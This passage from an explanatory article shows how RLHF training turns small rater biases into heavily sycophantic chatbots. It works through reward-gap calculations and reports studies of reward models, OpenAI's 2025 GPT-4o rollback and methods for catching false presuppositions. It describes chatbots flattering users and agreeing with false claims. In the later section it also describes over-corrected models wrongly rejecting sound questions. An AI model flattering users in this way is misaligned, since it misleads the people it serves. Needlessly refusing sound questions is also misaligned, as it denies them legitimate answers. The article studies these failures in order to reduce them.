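| The rater believes it | Help if they address the claim | Helps some raters, but fewer of the confident ones | Helps if the developer knows who believes it |
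| The rater accepts it for the sake of the task | Help only if the instructions say to check the prompt too | Little effect | Little effect |
| The rater defers to the user | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| The rater doesn't notice it | Help if they draw attention to the claim | Helps if the debate is about the claim | Little effect if the estimate is based on knowledge |

Quoted sources and debate can both help a rater who overlooked the claim, but only if someone has identified it first. A debate about which response is clearer wouldn't help. The adjusted formula is less useful here, because a rater who knows that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon would pass a knowledge test and count as reliable even after missing the claim in the prompt.

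WebGPT's rules require raters to consider unsupported information first, which partly corrects for raters who accept a question's claim for the sake of the task. If raters also had to check the claims in the question, they would have a clear reason to mark down a response that accepted a false claim.

None of the three methods alone stops a rater from rewarding agreement out of politeness. Sources and debate can convince a rater that the user is wrong, but the rater may still think it kinder not to say so. The judges in the COVID-19 study didn't face this conflict because they were deciding whether a claim was true and had no user to contradict. The adjusted formula could even make the problem worse if developers based reliability on knowledge alone. It would then give full weight to a rater who knows the Wall isn't visible from the Moon but chooses the response that says it is, to spare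 the user's feelings.

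## How biased ratings change the trained model

Some mistaken ratings will get past all these checks and into the reward model. Even if raters accept a false claim only slightly more often than they reject it, the chatbot can end up accepting it almost every time, because training steers it towards the response with the higher reward instead of copying the raters' split.

### From 55% of raters to 88% of responses

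Suppose two responses about the Great Wall differ only in whether they accept the user's claim, and 55% of raters choose the one that accepts it. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Suppose also that the chatbot accepts the claim in half of its responses before reinforcement learning. Developers then train it to earn a high reward, but they usually add a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The weight of this penalty is β. The best trade-off between the two gives each response a new probability:

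new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the new probabilities are scaled so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of accepting the claim by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from even to 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot now accepts the claim 88% of the time.

The result depends on how often the chatbot accepted the claim at first and on how strongly the penalty holds it back.

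| Raters choosing agreement | Chatbot agrees before training | β | Chatbot agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 52% | 50% | 0.1 | 69% |
| 45% | 50% | 0.1 | 12% |
| 55% | 50% | 1 | 55% |
| 55% | 10% | 0.1 | 45% |
| 55% | 1% | 0.1 | 7% |

Training exaggerates raters' good tendencies as much as their bad ones. If 55% of raters choose the correction, the trained chatbot accepts the claim only 12% of the time. The chatbot matches the raters only when β is 1 and the chatbot was undecided before training.

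The example assumes that all responses accepting the claim earn one reward and all corrections earn another. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' 55% exactly, that no other reward offsets the raters' bias, and that training continues until it reaches the best trade-off. Real training won't fully meet these conditions, so the 88% illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting how any particular chatbot will behave.

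Even so, the example suggests that small biases in preference data can have large effects on the trained model. Under the same assumptions, the 58% preference for wrong agreement in HH-RLHF would turn a chatbot that agreed half the time into one that agreed 96% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that such data contains only "localized agreement pressure".

### When training raises agreement

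Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens without assuming that all agreeing responses earn the same reward. Write p for the share of responses that accept a false claim before training. Their result, in the notation used here, is

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that accept the claim, M_correct is the average over those that correct it, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement rises if M_agree is larger than M_correct. In the Great Wall example, M_agree is about 7.4, M_correct is about 1, and Z is 4.2, so agreement rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

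The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, when the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. A rise from 1% to 7% is small in percentage points, but it means seven times as many false answers.

When training changes the model only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections. For each pair with one agreeing response and one correction, the share of raters who choose agreement can be converted into log-odds. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in average reward. Pairs in which both responses agree with the user, or both correct the user, don't directly measure this gap. A small part of a dataset can therefore determine whether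 training makes the chatbot agree more or less.

The average reward can mislead when training is stronger. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the absurd responses lose so heavily that the average reward for agreement is 0.09 below the reward for correction. Extremely gentle training would therefore reduce agreement by a tiny amount. With β at 1, however, agreement rises from 50% to 57%, and with β at 0.1 it rises to 98%, because the absurd responses become rare and the plausible ones more common. Developers who want to predict the effect of training should therefore compare the highest-scoring responses of each kind as well as the averages.

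Best-of-N selection can amplify a bias even when the reward gap is tiny. If every agreeing response scores slightly higher than every correction, a correction wins only when all N responses are corrections. If a chatbot agrees half the time, choosing the best of three responses raises agreement to 87.5%, and choosing the best of ten raises it to 99.9%.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

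Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using trivia and common misconceptions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges an answer the chatbot has already given.

For each prompt, a model wrote 128 responses, half when instructed to support the user and half when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

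Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. Style may also explain some of the scores that favoured agreement, because a model told to support the user may write more warmly or confidently, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. A few prompts had no error to correct, such as one that asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection on responses from a different model. Selecting from more responses increased agreement on prompts where the average score favoured agreement, and reduced it where the score favoured correction. The method partly guarantees this result, because the reward model that made the selections also produced the scores used to sort the prompts. But the result does show that the pattern also holds for responses that another model wrote without instructions to agree or correct.

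The researchers also found more sycophancy in a public chatbot after reinforcement learning than before it. That fits their account, but the chatbot's developers may have used a different reward model. The researchers also didn't measure how the people whose ratings trained the three reward models judged these prompts, so the experiment is better evidence that rewards shape a model's behaviour than that raters' judgements shape the rewards.

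### Penalising agreement with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

λ = β ln(M_agree / M_correct), or 0 if this is negative

In the Great Wall example, λ is 0.1 × ln(7.4), or about 0.20. This cancels the reward gap, so the chatbot continues to accept the claim in half of its responses. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained chatbot's behaviour least. But a chatbot that was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning stays as sycophantic as it was.

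Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of effort, so the researchers suggest using one penalty for all false claims. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. They have not tested their own version.

The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement. This is difficult when a response accepts a claim implicitly, and the chatbot might learn to agree in ways the program misses. Developers also have to know which prompts contain false claims, or they may penalise the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. If they already have a reliable list of those prompts, they could use it to correct the ratings directly.

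### Whether the raters or the reward model are at fault

A reward model can also score a response higher for a feature that raters don't favour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this by changing one feature of a response at a time and having both people and reward models evaluate the results.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response twice, first to add a feature, such as technical jargon, and then to remove it from the new version. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

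| Feature added | People choosing the version with it | Reward models scoring it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly below people |

The reward models favored length and jargon more strongly than the people in the experiment did. Their training data may explain this. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the original raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany expert answers, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

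The same could happen with agreement. Most claims in prompts are probably true, so agreeing with the user is usually correct. A reward model trained on such data might learn to reward agreement even if every rater was well informed and cared only about truth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* didn't find this for agreement, but its prompts weren't designed to test it. They expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewriting mainly made responses more validating. Raters who like validation such as "You're absolutely right to ask" may still reject a false statement about the Great Wall.

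The 50% figure also doesn't show that the raters were unbiased. After the researchers removed ties and split votes, 85 pairs remained, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't distinguish unbiased raters from raters who choose agreement 55% of the time, a bias that was enough to produce 88% agreement in the earlier example.

People and reward models also chose the agreeable version on different pairs. They disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, not far below the 50% expected by chance. Noise in the human judgments may explain much of this disagreement, since the three people agreed with one another about as often as random choices would.

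The researchers tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the response with the added feature was the rejected one. This clearly reduced the preference for jargon and vague wording. The reward models also chose the agreeable version 7.9 points less often, but their disagreement with people rose to 44.4%. Neither of these two changes was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured agreement slightly less than people did before this training.

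Replacing human raters with AI judges may make the problem worse. Three commercial models used as judges preferred the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time.

### When users rate replies to their own claims

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

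The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It thought that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

In a constructed example, a modest change in the weight given to user feedback determines whether training makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic. Suppose the chatbot starts out agreeing half the time and β is 0.1. The main reward scores a correction 0.20 higher than a sycophantic response, while user feedback scores the sycophantic response 0.40 higher. If feedback makes up 25% of the total, the correction scores 0.05 higher overall, and the chatbot ends up agreeing 38% of the time. If feedback makes up 45%, the sycophantic response scores 0.07 higher,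 and the chatbot ends up agreeing 67% of the time.

With this kind of feedback, the person who made the claim also rates the response. A user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may give a correction a thumbs-down because it seems wrong. Nobody else sees the response, and the user has no second response to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses, because some will reward agreement with their own mistakes. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this conjecture.

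OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. If users favour agreement, a model that their ratings helped make sycophantic will pass this kind of test. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and said it would add one.

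OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery, which people can tire of, but it is less likely to help with factual errors, because a user who never learns the truth about the Great Wall has no reason to become dissatisfied.

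The case is weaker evidence about factual claims than about flattery, because the fault OpenAI described concerned emotional validation more than false statements. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that separated the effect of the feedback reward from that of the other changes.

### The cost of rewarding contradiction

A developer might respond by rewarding chatbots for challenging users, but the chatbots might then challenge true claims too. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for catching false presuppositions, using questions with and without them. In general, the better a method was at catching false presuppositions, the more often it challenged true ones.

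The table shows some results for Gemini 3 Flash, which answered questions about cancer without access to outside documents. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. On sound questions, a 5 means the chatbot answered normally, and a 1 means it wrongly rejected the question. The last column, calculated from the published scores, assumes that 13% of questions contain a false presupposition.

| Method | False presuppositions: scored 5 | Sound questions: scored 5 | Sound questions: scored 1 | Weighted average |
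|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 0% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on false presuppositions only | 97% | 21% | 15% | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 1% | 4.65 |
| First ask whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 94% | 1.66 |

The 13% figure comes from 100 questions that people asked chatbots, so the true share could easily be 8% or 20%. The figure is lower than the 25% that Yu and colleagues found on Reddit. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

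Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly works best overall. In these results, though, the prompt tuned on questions with and without false presuppositions did just as well, and it would do better if false presuppositions were more common. The large losses came from methods that gave too little weight to questions without false presuppositions.

In the most extreme result, a chatbot that the researchers trained on corrections wrongly rejected every sound question about cancer. This is probably because all the cancer questions in its training data contained false presuppositions, while the sound questions came from a general science dataset. The chatbot could therefore have learned that any question about cancer needs correcting. A reward model could make the same mistake if its training data included users' opinions only when those opinions were false, as in the misconception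 experiment.

The methods' main weakness was fact-checking. When Gemini checked individual presuppositions from the cancer questions, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. If each question had one presupposition and 13% of them were false, about five out of six rejections would be mistakes. Web search didn't help on these questions. On simpler questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Gemini accepted 74% of true presuppositions without search and 76% with it.

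Penalising agreement on every prompt carries the same risk, but the damage depends on how well raters tell true claims from false ones. HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement almost equally whether the user was wrong (58%) or right (59%). Under the assumptions of the Great Wall example, a penalty just large enough to stop agreement with false claims from rising would also remove most of the reward for agreeing with true ones. A chatbot that began by accepting half of the true claims would end up accepting 60% of them, compared with 97% without the penalty. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement 55% of the time when the user was wrong and 74% when the user was right. The penalty needed there is smaller and the reward for accepting true claims is larger, so the chatbot would still accept more than 99% of them.
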